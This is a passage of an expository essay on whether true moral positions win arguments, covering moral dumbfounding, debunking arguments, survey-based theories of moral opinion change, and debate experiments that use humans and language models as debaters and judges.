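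The researchers tested whether thoughts of harm cause condemnation. Some participants read a list of ways things could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing. Others read a list of neutral changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. In a version where Julie and Mark were cousins, the average wrongness rating was 5.04 out of 7 after the first list and 4.57 after the second. In a story about a laboratory assistant who eats part of a corpse, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. So thinking about risk makes people's judgments slightly harsher, but most of the condemnation was there without the prompt.

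These studies suggest that most people have reasons for most of their moral judgments, that some people sometimes don't, and that nobody has measured well how often the reasons produce the judgments. This weakens Haidt's support for the objection but doesn't answer it. Singer and Posner were not dumbfounded, since they had many reasons, but they could still disagree about the last one.

### Disagreements that depend on facts

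One reply is that moral disputes often end before they reach contested intuitions, because the two sides disagree about facts. Four of the six premises in the argument about pork are factual, and someone who accepts the other two may buy pork only because they think pigs on farms live well. Even a claim that sounds like a final moral premise may depend on facts. In Royzman's third study, 42% of the students agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When the researchers asked them why, about 71% of the answers mentioned bad consequences for people in general. If that is their real reason, evidence about those consequences should matter to them.

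But moral judgments can also shape beliefs about facts. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues found in 1991 that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and people who thought it begins later generally didn't. They concluded that beliefs about when life begins influence moral judgments. Haidt replies that people may instead come to believe that life begins at conception because they feel that abortion is wrong. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews evidence that moral judgments can bias later reasoning even when people have nothing personal at stake. When a factual claim is refuted, someone who reasons this way will find another one.

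The abortion example has a further problem, because "life begins at conception" is only partly a factual claim. Biologists can describe what happens at fertilisation and when a fetus's brain develops, but they can't discover when killing it becomes as serious as killing a child. Two people could agree on all the biology and still disagree about that.

Facts help true moral positions only if false ones tend to rely on factual errors. Fitzhugh's defence of slavery relied on such errors, but a defender of factory farming can accept that pigs suffer terribly and say that it doesn't matter, which leaves no factual error to correct.

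### Intuitions that both sides share

An argument can use premises that people can't check by observation, as long as both sides accept them. *Regarding The Last Frontier Of Bigotry* uses this idea to avoid the dispute about species. Everyone in the debate already agrees that clear cases of cruelty to animals are wrong, so the paper can leave open whether we may favour human interests over those of animals. Someone who opposes factory farming can therefore drop premise 6 and ask what makes it wrong to set dogs on each other for entertainment. If the answer is that it causes terrible suffering for a minor pleasure, the same seems to be true of factory farming. An opponent who thinks human suffering matters a thousand times more than a pig's still has to answer this argument.

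The argument is better because it requires people to accept less. A meat-eater can still deny its bridging premise by saying that people who watch dog fights enjoy the suffering itself, whereas people who eat pork would be happy if the pig had felt nothing. The difference is real, but the two sides may disagree about how much it matters. People tend to argue about unclear cases, where they share fewer intuitions.

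As in the village where people think distance matters, shared intuitions give the true position an advantage only if they are mostly correct, and we can't establish that by counting the people who hold them.

### Checking an intuition indirectly

We can, however, look for signs that something has distorted an intuition. If a person's verdict changes with the order of the questions, as many philosophers' verdicts do, at least one of their answers is unreliable. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, turn this into a general method. To *debunk* a belief, in their sense, is to show that a person holds it on bad grounds, which doesn't prove that the belief is false. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

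1. A certain difference is the main reason why someone judges two similar cases differently.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. So the person is not justified in holding at least one of the two judgments.

Psychologists can support the first premise with experiments that change one feature of a case and check whether people's verdicts change. Kumar and May illustrate this with a 2011 study of parole decisions by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. A judge's hunger has no bearing on whether an applicant deserves prison, so some of these decisions were unjustified. Kumar and May point out that the well-fed judges may have been too lenient, rather than the hungry ones too harsh, as commentators often infer. They add that a strong debunking argument would need many experiments.

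The method could help with the dispute about pigs. In another of their examples, Dana tries to convince Frank, who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms. Suppose Frank discovers that he judges the two differently only because he is used to dogs and has never met a farmed pig. He may find it obvious that familiarity is irrelevant, even if he would never accept that species is. He then has to change one of his verdicts, and if he has more reason to condemn dog fighting than to accept factory farming, he should condemn both. Dana no longer needs the premise that species is irrelevant, and can rely instead on the premise about familiarity, which Frank accepts, and a claim about what causes his judgments, which psychologists can test.

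Kumar and May acknowledge limits to this method. The second premise is itself a moral judgment, so the method works only where people agree more about what is irrelevant than about the original question. How someone describes the difference also matters. If people accept affirmative action for Black applicants but not for white ones, a critic could say they are responding to skin colour, which sounds irrelevant. But they may be responding to a history of mistreatment, which sounds relevant.

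They also reject attempts to debunk whole classes of moral belief at once. They argue that such attempts identify either an influence that may be legitimate or one that is too weak to explain the beliefs. For example, the order and wording of cases are morally irrelevant, but according to an analysis they cite, about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when these change. Disgust unrelated to the case, such as disgust caused by a bad smell, makes moral judgments only slightly harsher, and perhaps no harsher once researchers allow for unpublished studies. So debunking can remove particular intuitions from a debate, but it won't leave one side without any.

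An intuition can also pass every test of this kind and still be wrong, just as bathroom scales that always add three kilograms give consistent readings. A slaveholder's belief that he may own people might stay the same regardless of the order of the questions, their wording or how recently he ate. Debunking it requires the premise that race is morally irrelevant, which he denies.

### The comparison with mathematics

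Arguments in mathematics also end in premises that nobody has observed. A proof about whole numbers may depend on the axiom that every whole number has another one after it, and nobody has checked them all. In logic, if someone doubts that "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*" together imply "*q*", any argument for that inference will probably use a step of the same kind. Yet a mathematician who defends a false claim against a competent opponent will normally lose. So unobserved premises aren't enough to remove the advantage of defending a true position.

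Mackie and Harman held that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs. Kumar and May, citing the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane's work on mathematics and morality, write that even if this is true, it is controversial whether learning it would make those beliefs unjustified.

Moral philosophers often lack the agreement about starting points that mathematicians usually have. Mathematicians also get stuck when they lack it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, if those axioms are consistent. Mathematicians who want to settle it have to argue for new axioms, and they disagree about which ones are plausible. Checking proofs by computer can't resolve that disagreement, because it only shows that a proof follows from its axioms.

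Mathematicians can live with such a disagreement by working out what follows from each set of axioms. Moral disagreements are harder to leave open, because a shopper still has to decide whether to buy the pork. Mathematics also gets support from its successful use in science and engineering, such as in building bridges, but nobody can test premise 6 that way. The comparison is therefore a defense against the charge that moral premises must be arbitrary because no one can see them, but it doesn't help a debater whose opponent rejects those premises.

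### Where an advantage could remain

The objection still allows true moral positions an advantage, but only in disputes where the two sides share enough premises. Some of Fogelin's critics are more optimistic about other disputes. Wright distinguishes his claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally, for instance by both suspending judgment when they have run out of arguments. That may be the most reasonable response, but the side that was right still doesn't win the argument.

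How large an advantage remains overall depends on how often debates end in contested intuitions, and on which way the audience leans when they do. Let *f* be the share of debates that common premises can settle, *a* the true side's chance of winning those, and *b* its chance of winning the others. Its overall chance of winning, called *q* earlier, is then:

*q* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

Suppose common premises can settle 60% of debates, and the true side wins 70% of those and half of the rest. Then *q* is 0.62. If audiences lean slightly towards the false intuition, so that *b* is 0.4, *q* falls to 0.58. But if common premises can settle only 20% of debates and *b* is still 0.4, *q* is 0.46, and the true side loses more often than it wins.

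Nobody knows the real values, and *a* can itself be below 0.5. Two plantation owners who share the moral premise that only the owners' profits matter could have a well-informed debate about whether to free the people they enslave. They can check every fact in their account books, and the one with the better figures may win by arguing that slavery should continue.

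## Changes in public moral opinion

Pollsters have recorded which moral opinions gained ground over several decades, although nobody can count how often the true side wins moral arguments. If true positions have an advantage and people keep arguing about the same questions, public opinion should move towards the truth. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have a theory that predicts much of the change in opinion from the arguments on each side, without assuming that any moral opinion is true.

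### The moral argument theory

Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, proposed that an argument succeeds when it fits its audience's values. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out the theory in four assumptions:

1. People hear arguments about moral questions in daily life.
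2. Nearly everyone cares about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, but only some people care much about loyalty, authority and purity.
3. People agree about which kinds of argument support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument they care about.

Psychologists call arguments about harm, fairness and liberty *individualizing*, because they concern how individuals fare, and arguments about loyalty, authority and purity *binding*, because they concern the group and its order. In one American sample, liberals scored 3.7 out of 5 for how much they cared about individualizing concerns and 1.8 for binding ones, while conservatives scored 3.2 and 2.9. The theory simplifies this pattern by treating everyone as either a liberal, who responds only to individualizing arguments, or a conservative, who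 responds equally to both kinds.

An opinion's *argument advantage* is how much more individualizing arguments support it than the opposite opinion. To measure it, researchers ask people a moral question and have them tick, from a list of general arguments such as "someone is denied his or her rights", those that could justify their own answer. They then tick the arguments that someone on the other side might use. If a person ticks two of the four individualizing arguments for "yes" and one of the four for "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The opinion's score is the average over all raters and can range from −1 to 1.

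In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found broad agreement about which arguments support which positions between men and women, liberals and conservatives, and people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. For example, someone who opposes same-sex marriage can still see that its supporters appeal to fairness.

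Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a model of how arguments change moral opinion. Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. Each person hears one argument for the opinion of someone chosen at random. In each group, about 250 opponents hear an argument in favour and 250 supporters hear one against. If one in five of these conservatives changes their mind, 50 move each way and the group still has 500 supporters. Suppose one in five of the liberal opponents is also persuaded by an argument in favour, but only one in ten of the liberal supporters is persuaded by an argument against. Then 50 liberals become supporters and 25 become opponents, which leaves 525 liberal supporters.

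The town now has slightly more supporters, so conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favour. In the next round about 51 of them move one way and 49 the other. In general, the share of conservatives with the advantaged opinion grows in each round by

*d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*)

where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *s* is the chance that it changes a conservative's mind if they disagree with it, *q* is the share of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who already hold the opinion. Conservatives therefore follow liberals from behind.

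### Tests in the United States

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues tested the theory on 74 moral issues from a survey that, as Nautilus reports, covered 1972 to 2016. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the balance of individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little. Support for gay rights, which people defended on grounds of fairness and opposed on grounds of authority and purity, grew quickly. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly, which Strimling, quoted by Stockholm University, attributes to both sides having powerful arguments.

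In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tested the theory by registering a forecast before the next survey came out. The forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 opinions, where guessing would give about 50%. Its average squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a forecast of no change. Extending past trends gave the same error as the theory but got only 60% of the directions right. Leaving out 14 questions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol raised the theory's success rate to 76%, but the researchers had not planned that exclusion.

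If arguments cause the drift, liberals who argue more should have moved further. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in two surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Among liberals, discussing politics one standard deviation more often was associated with 1.13 times the odds of holding the advantaged opinion, equivalent to a rise from 70% to about 72.5%. Among conservatives, there was almost no difference in one survey, and in the other, frequent talkers were slightly less likely to hold the advantaged opinion.

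The small reversal among conservatives could mean that people who talk about politics a lot learn what their own side thinks, although the other survey doesn't support that idea. Respondents reported their habits only once, so the results don't show whether talking changed their opinions or their opinions made them want to talk.

Jansson and Strimling ran an experiment, which avoids that problem. They asked Americans to rate nine moral statements from −100 to 100, and to rate them again about a week later. Before the second rating, some participants read a short argument for each statement. The analysis covers 375 people who finished both parts and passed the attention checks. The table gives the average change in agreement:

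| Arguments read | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | −5.5 | 4.5 |
| Care and fairness | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Compared with reading nothing, care and fairness arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points on a 200-point scale. Binding arguments moved conservatives by 8 points and had no reliable effect on liberals. These results support the fourth assumption well. However, participants gave their ratings immediately after reading, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

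Liberals tend to favour some of the statements, such as that same-sex marriage should be legal, and conservatives tend to favour others, such as that cutting military funding would be a mistake. The care argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women. People on either side of an issue can therefore use arguments from care and fairness. Participants read arguments for only one side. The experiment shows which kinds of argument persuade people, but not that the better-supported conclusion wins when both sides speak.

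### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Strimling and colleagues tested the theory globally with two families of surveys that began in the 1980s. They had 965 people in Greece and the United States rate the arguments, and the two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly. In the preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with change in opinion at 0.87 across 10 issues in 50 societies, and at 0.54 across 15 other issues in 14 societies. With all the data, the correlation across 33 issues was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation. An advantage in binding arguments correlated negatively with change in opinion, at −0.65.

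These are some of the results from the full data. A factor of 1.90 means that the odds of someone holding the opinion nearly doubled in ten years, which would raise the share of people who hold it from 50% to about 66%.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds multiplied in ten years by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.70 |
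| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The researchers say the prediction clearly failed for immigrants' rights, and suggest that people may have become more worried about the economic and social effects of immigration as the number of migrants grew. The prediction also failed for beating children, which became more accepted even though individualizing arguments count against it. Opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 issues and in the opposite direction on 11. For the other three, either the advantage or the change was zero. Most of the misses were small or concerned issues on which neither side had much of an advantage.

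The successes are also less independent than they look. Thirteen of the 19 concern sex, childbearing, marriage or gender roles, and some questions nearly repeat others. A single change in attitudes to sexual freedom could have produced many of them, just as a shared culture can produce the same result in five debates. As the model implies, opinion moved faster in societies whose people cared more about individualizing arguments relative to binding ones, but such societies may differ in many other ways.

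The scores may also be biased because the raters judged the arguments after most of the change had happened. If people come to describe whichever opinion is winning as the fair one, the scores partly reflect the outcome. The agreement between supporters and opponents makes this less likely, and the American forecast partly avoids the problem because it used the scores to predict results nobody had seen.

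### Why the narrower group wins

In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the drift in public moral opinion to "liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments". In their model, liberals respond to fewer kinds of argument than conservatives do, and moral truth is not a factor.

The same arithmetic applies to any group that refuses to consider some arguments. Suppose half the town cares only about what scripture permits, and the other half cares about both scripture and harm. The first half will move mainly towards opinions that scripture supports, and the second half will follow. If scripture permits slavery, the town will drift towards accepting it, however much the second half cares about the suffering of slaves.

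This is not a structural advantage, because it depends on what audiences care about. A moral realist can answer that audiences care about harm and fairness because these matter, and that many ignore appeals to purity and authority because these matter less. Liberals' refusal to listen to such appeals would then filter out bad arguments, and opinion would drift towards the truth. There also seems to be no large group that ignores harm and fairness but listens to appeals to purity and authority. According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, many people hardly value binding arguments (such as those from purity and authority), and almost nobody values them more than individualizing ones (those from harm and fairness).

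That near-universal acceptance is some evidence for moral realism, but humans share an evolutionary history and depend on one another's help, so they might all care about harm and fairness whether or not there are moral truths. Someone who thinks we can wrong the dead will also say that the filter removes good arguments. For example, a son who breaks his promise to visit his mother's grave harms nobody alive, and the case against him may rest largely on loyalty.

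The ratings also don't measure the quality of an argument. Fitzhugh said that slavery protected people who could not look after themselves. This appeals to care for the weak, so it counts as an individualizing argument even though what he said about enslaved people was false. An opinion can therefore have a high argument advantage because its supporters have many bad arguments of popular kinds.

### Wealth and the spread of values

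The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a broader case for the realist reading. He says that views on war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and much else have moved in one direction for centuries in nearly every society, and that we should expect this if people have some access to objective moral truths. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this argument in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* and replies that wealth explains the changes better.

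Hanson relies on research that compares values across countries. One of the two main ways in which national values differ correlates strongly with average wealth. Richer countries hold more of the values that Huemer calls progress, countries adopt more of them as they grow richer, and unusually large jumps in wealth come with unusually large jumps in these values. But within a country, the rich don't hold them more than the poor do. Hanson infers that these values depend on the society's wealth rather than the individual's.

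He also argues that the changes don't look like learning. People who know what the rest of the world thinks should learn from it, so moral learning can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time. And a perfectly rational learner's confidence shouldn't climb steadily, because if you expect to be 70% confident of something tomorrow, you already have reason to be 70% confident today. The second point is weaker because real people don't anticipate arguments they haven't heard. In Eriksson and Strimling's model, opinion climbs steadily even though people change their minds only when they hear an argument.

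Wealth alone doesn't explain why acceptance of homosexuality grew much faster than acceptance of abortion in the same countries over the same decades. Strimling and colleagues say they know of no attempt by modernization theorists to explain such differences between issues. But wealth and argument could work together. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that prosperity makes people care less about security and more about self-expression and individual rights. In the model, that would increase the share of liberals and speed up the drift.

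A third explanation is that one set of values is spreading from influential countries and institutions. On this account, governments adopt the norms of a global elite to gain acceptance abroad, and their populations may then follow. Values might also be changing in many places at once. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* assumes that people worldwide increasingly value liberty and care, and value purity less. The moral argument theory does not require such a shift, because the people in its model change their opinions without changing what they care about.

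Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at cases where they make different predictions:

- *Countries that become poorer.* If wealth drives the change, opinion should stall or reverse. If arguments drive it, opinion should keep moving as long as people keep arguing.
- *Rich countries that restrict discussion.* Strimling told Nautilus that the process can't work unless people actually discuss the issues. If opinion moves as fast in rich countries with censorship as in rich countries without it, that favours wealth.
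- *Issues on which influential countries hold the disadvantaged opinion.* If values spread by imitation, other countries should follow them anyway, and the people with most contact abroad should change first.

The global study does not cleanly test the second prediction, because its registered analysis left out societies with little press freedom and its wider analysis added both those societies and more issues.

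None of these tests would show whether the winning opinions are true. Even if argument explained every change, a noncognitivist could say that people's attitudes had shifted towards what most of them already cared about. A realist would do better to predict that opinions gain ground because of *good* arguments. To test this, researchers could give people strong and weak arguments of the same kind, such as a harm argument with accurate facts and one with false facts. They could then see whether only the strong ones still persuade people who have checked the facts and heard the replies. That result would show that the process favours sound reasoning about agreed values, although people could still agree on the wrong values.

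### Abolition and other historical cases

The most impressive examples of moral change happened before opinion polls existed. Kumar and Campbell argue that better knowledge of other people, together with consistency reasoning, helped turn opinion against slavery. Agnes Tam, another philosopher, argues that British abolitionists succeeded because they gave Britons compelling reasons to redefine British honour. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden argue that the historical evidence can't support such claims.

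One difficulty in explaining changes in public moral opinion is the lack of data about individuals. Suppose 40% of a population learned how brutal slavery was, and 40% turned against it. These could be the same people, but they could also be two entirely different groups, in which case learning the facts changed nobody's mind. Historians usually know even less, because they can show that information became available but not that people absorbed it. The internet, for example, has given people far more access to science, yet average scientific knowledge has barely risen.

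The order of events is also uncertain. Someone who already disliked slavery may have looked for reports about it, and speakers may have joined a cause that was already winning. Or a third factor may have changed both what people knew and what they valued. Rehren and Blunden mention prosperity, education, religion, personality and pressure to conform.

Even if learning the facts turned people against slavery, it may have done so by making them feel sympathy, guilt or outrage. Research on contact between groups suggests this, since contact seems to reduce prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

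Rehren and Blunden conclude that this way of arguing from history cannot work for now, because nobody has the data it needs. But their conclusion covers only the idea that reasoning directly changed many people's minds. An argument like Lincoln's might have convinced a few people, and laws, prestige and conformity might then have spread their view. True positions could have an advantage among those few even if most people never weighed the arguments.

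The moral argument theory has better evidence than the historical cases do, but that evidence has some of the same gaps. The surveys mostly sample different people each time, so they can't track one person from hearing an argument to changing their mind. Jansson and Strimling's experiment follows individuals, but only for a short time, and the forecast uses arguments measured before the results were released. Neither rules out wealth or imitation as a cause of the long-term shift in opinion.

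### Moral language in books

*On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that moral concern has been expanding. Jetter counted morally universal language, which expresses concern for people in general, in 15 million books from 1800 to 2000. It became markedly less common in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, and he found the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Language about reason was associated with universal moral language, but more strongly with *communal* moral language, which expresses concern for one's own group. That stronger association is surprising if reasoning widens people's moral concern.

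Word counts, however, measure opinion only indirectly. Authors may stop writing about a principle because everyone accepts it, just as few people now publish books arguing that slavery is wrong. The mix of books may also have changed, and a larger share of technical manuals would make all moral language rarer. Jetter's data end in 2000 and overlap with the global surveys for less than twenty years, so the decline he found is compatible with growing acceptance of homosexuality since the 1980s. The decline is harder to reconcile with Huemer's account, in which opinion moves steadily in one direction over centuries, because a growing concern for everyone should have appeared more often in what people wrote.

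## Experiments on who wins moral arguments

Opinion surveys and old books can show which moral views spread, but not who won a particular argument or whether the winner was right. Researchers can get better evidence on both by staging arguments. Many now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because one model can argue either side of a question thousands of times.

### The ideal experiment

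To measure a truth advantage, researchers would recruit pairs of equally skilled debaters and assign them sides of a moral question by coin toss. Each pair would later swap sides and debate the question again before new judges. All the judges would start undecided. The researchers would also need to know, independently of the debates, which side is right. They could then count how often that side won.

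Swapping sides cancels out any remaining difference in skill. Suppose Ana is a better debater than Ben, and beats him 70% of the time when she defends the true side and 60% of the time when she defends the false one. The true side then wins 70% of the time when Ana defends it and 40% when Ben does, for an average of 55%.

Random assignment matters because the two sides may otherwise face different audiences. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 changed people's minds more when they supported a policy than when they opposed it. But the researchers had not assigned the stances at random, so the people who heard arguments for the policy may have been easier to persuade than those who heard arguments against it.

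The experiment would also have to be large. If the true side wins 55% of debates, researchers would need about 780 independent debates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. They would need many different questions too, because 780 debates about the same ten questions would mostly measure what judges think about those ten.

These experiments are expensive but possible. The main obstacle is deciding which side is right, since people who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat pigs will also disagree about which side of that debate to label as true.

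One substitute for a known true answer is the answer that most people accept. Suppose 80% of the public thinks an act is wrong, and researchers label that answer as true and recruit their judges from the public. Even if the debates change nobody's mind, the "true" side wins 80% of the verdicts. In a society where most people approved of slavery, researchers using the same procedure would label the pro-slavery position as true and conclude that truth has an advantage when that position won.

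Using undecided judges only partly solves this problem, because someone with no opinion about an act may still share the intuitions that led others to condemn it. Researchers could instead record each judge's opinion before and after the debate and count only the changes. But judges may move towards a popular view because its arguments are more familiar, or because they don't want to seem odd.

A better option is to choose disputes in which both sides accept the same moral premise but disagree about a fact. For example, two debaters might agree that a charity should fund whichever of two treatments saves more lives, then argue from incomplete records about which one does. The researchers would know the answer from the full records. This would measure how often the true side wins when shared premises can settle a debate, but not when the premises themselves are in dispute.

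### Debates with known answers

Experiments on factual questions can measure whether debate leads people to the truth, because researchers know the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy did not improve.

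Even on factual questions, the truth's advantage in debate depends on who is judging. The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a question as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often.

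*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a truth advantage across four experiments. Language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing against it. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident and about 17 points for people who began 90% confident. Perhaps confident people knew enough to check what the model told them. If so, truth may have the least effect on undecided judges, whom the ideal experiment needs for fairness.

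Some of that gap may come from the way companies train language models. Models assigned a false position conceded much more often, and a persuader who concedes usually fails. Excluding the conversations with concessions reduced the estimated advantage by about a fifth and left it just short of statistical significance. A human advocate who never concedes might not have the same difficulty defending a falsehood.

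### People who draw a side at random

Student debating competitions meet most of the conditions for the ideal experiment, since the debaters are skilled and the organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. In one debate, half the teams had to argue that the EU's introduction of free movement was regrettable. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and then argued for an hour in front of experienced adjudicators.

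The two groups had the same average beliefs before they learned which side they would argue. After preparing, debaters for the motion rated factual claims that supported it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters against it did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing for the motion would win in other rooms. After an hour of hearing the other side, these gaps were about 5 and 8 points, respectively. The researchers paid for accurate answers, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no reliable difference.

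Debaters therefore come to believe in whichever side they are assigned, so their sincerity is poor evidence that they are right. Sincerity may still help them win, since Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores. That helps true positions only if people are already more likely to believe them than false ones.

These results are about persuasion, because nobody knows which side of each motion was right. Even if somebody did, the competitions would probably understate any advantage from being right. Motion writers try to choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they tend to reject a motion if the truth makes one side much easier to defend.

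### Concession, confidence and a philosophy course

On ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, analysed 3,051 of these debates. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply, and the researchers tested which strategies predicted a delta. These are some of the coefficients, where zero would mean no association:

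| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | 0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | 0.39 |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting attention | −0.48 |

In one debate, the poster preferred a high salary in an unpleasant job to a lower salary in an enjoyable one. A reply that began by pointing out a flaw in this reasoning failed. A successful reply agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that loving your work matters more after that. Not all the debates in the data are moral, and this one is about how to live well, which is not obviously a moral question.

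Freeborn and colleagues explain the value of concessions with a model in which evidence affects a claim *P* through a background assumption *M*, such as that a source is reliable. Once two people have seen the same evidence, the gap between the probabilities they give *P* is

*δ* × |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the probabilities they give *M*, and *δ* is how much more probable *P* is if *M* is true than if it is false. Suppose *δ* is 0.5, and the two people give *M* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. They then differ by 0.3 about *P*. If a concession reduces their gap about *M* from 0.6 to 0.2, their gap about *P* shrinks to 0.1.

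The formula is the same whether *P* is true or false, and someone defending a false position can concede minor points as easily as anyone else. So concessions may help people agree without helping them agree on the truth.

The result for logic shows what tends to come before a change of mind on one forum, but not that good reasoning puts people off. The labels may mark replies that mention evidence rather than replies that use it well, and the researchers inspected only 200 labelled replies by hand. They also did not control for the topic or length of a reply, and people may turn to evidence when they are arguing with someone stubborn.

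Discussion can also make people more confident in the views they already hold, though many philosophers think you should become less sure of a view when you learn that someone equally well placed to judge it disagrees. Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral discourse boosts confidence in moral judgments*, measured people's confidence before and after they encountered moral discussion of a controversial issue, and found that it rose. Suppose two people hold opposite views, each 70% sure, and both leave a discussion 80% sure. The one who is right has moved towards the truth and the other has moved equally far away from it, so the average probability they give the true view is 50% both before and after.

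Longer exposure to arguments can change people's views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students in a moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students judged acts such as eating meat and having an abortion on a seven-point scale. Across 12 controversies, the philosophy students' answers changed by about a quarter of a point more than the other students'. Students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but were no more likely to change their views.

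The researchers measured how far each answer moved, regardless of direction, so a student who came to approve of eating meat counted the same as one who came to condemn it. The students also chose whether to take the course, although the two groups began with similar views. The study is fairly good evidence that teaching moral philosophy changes minds, but it doesn't show whether the students ended up closer to the truth.

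### The same model on both sides

A language model can defend both sides of a question, which removes differences in general ability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025) came closest to the ideal experiment for moral questions. They used 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, and four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times, and then again in different words, to find its opinion. They kept only the questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. In the main set of debates, each model argued both sides against each of the others, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners.

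All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. But when GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for both sides, it tended to rate the ones against the model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into defending something they don't believe and so produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt the same is true of AI.

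A simpler explanation is that the judge had learned opinions similar to the debating models' from similar training text. A model defending its own opinion would then often win because the judge already agreed, even against a better argument. In the main debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing opinions played a large part in this.

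But the judge would also keep choosing the same side if that side were easier to defend. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the judge for a verdict before each debate and seeing how often the debate changed it. Carro and colleagues did not do this, and their questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment measures persuasiveness and not whether true positions have an advantage.

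In a separate set of debates, the models took turns, and the judge favoured whichever spoke second. The second speaker could answer its opponent's latest argument and had the last word. A fair test would have to control for speaking order as well as for who chooses the first example.

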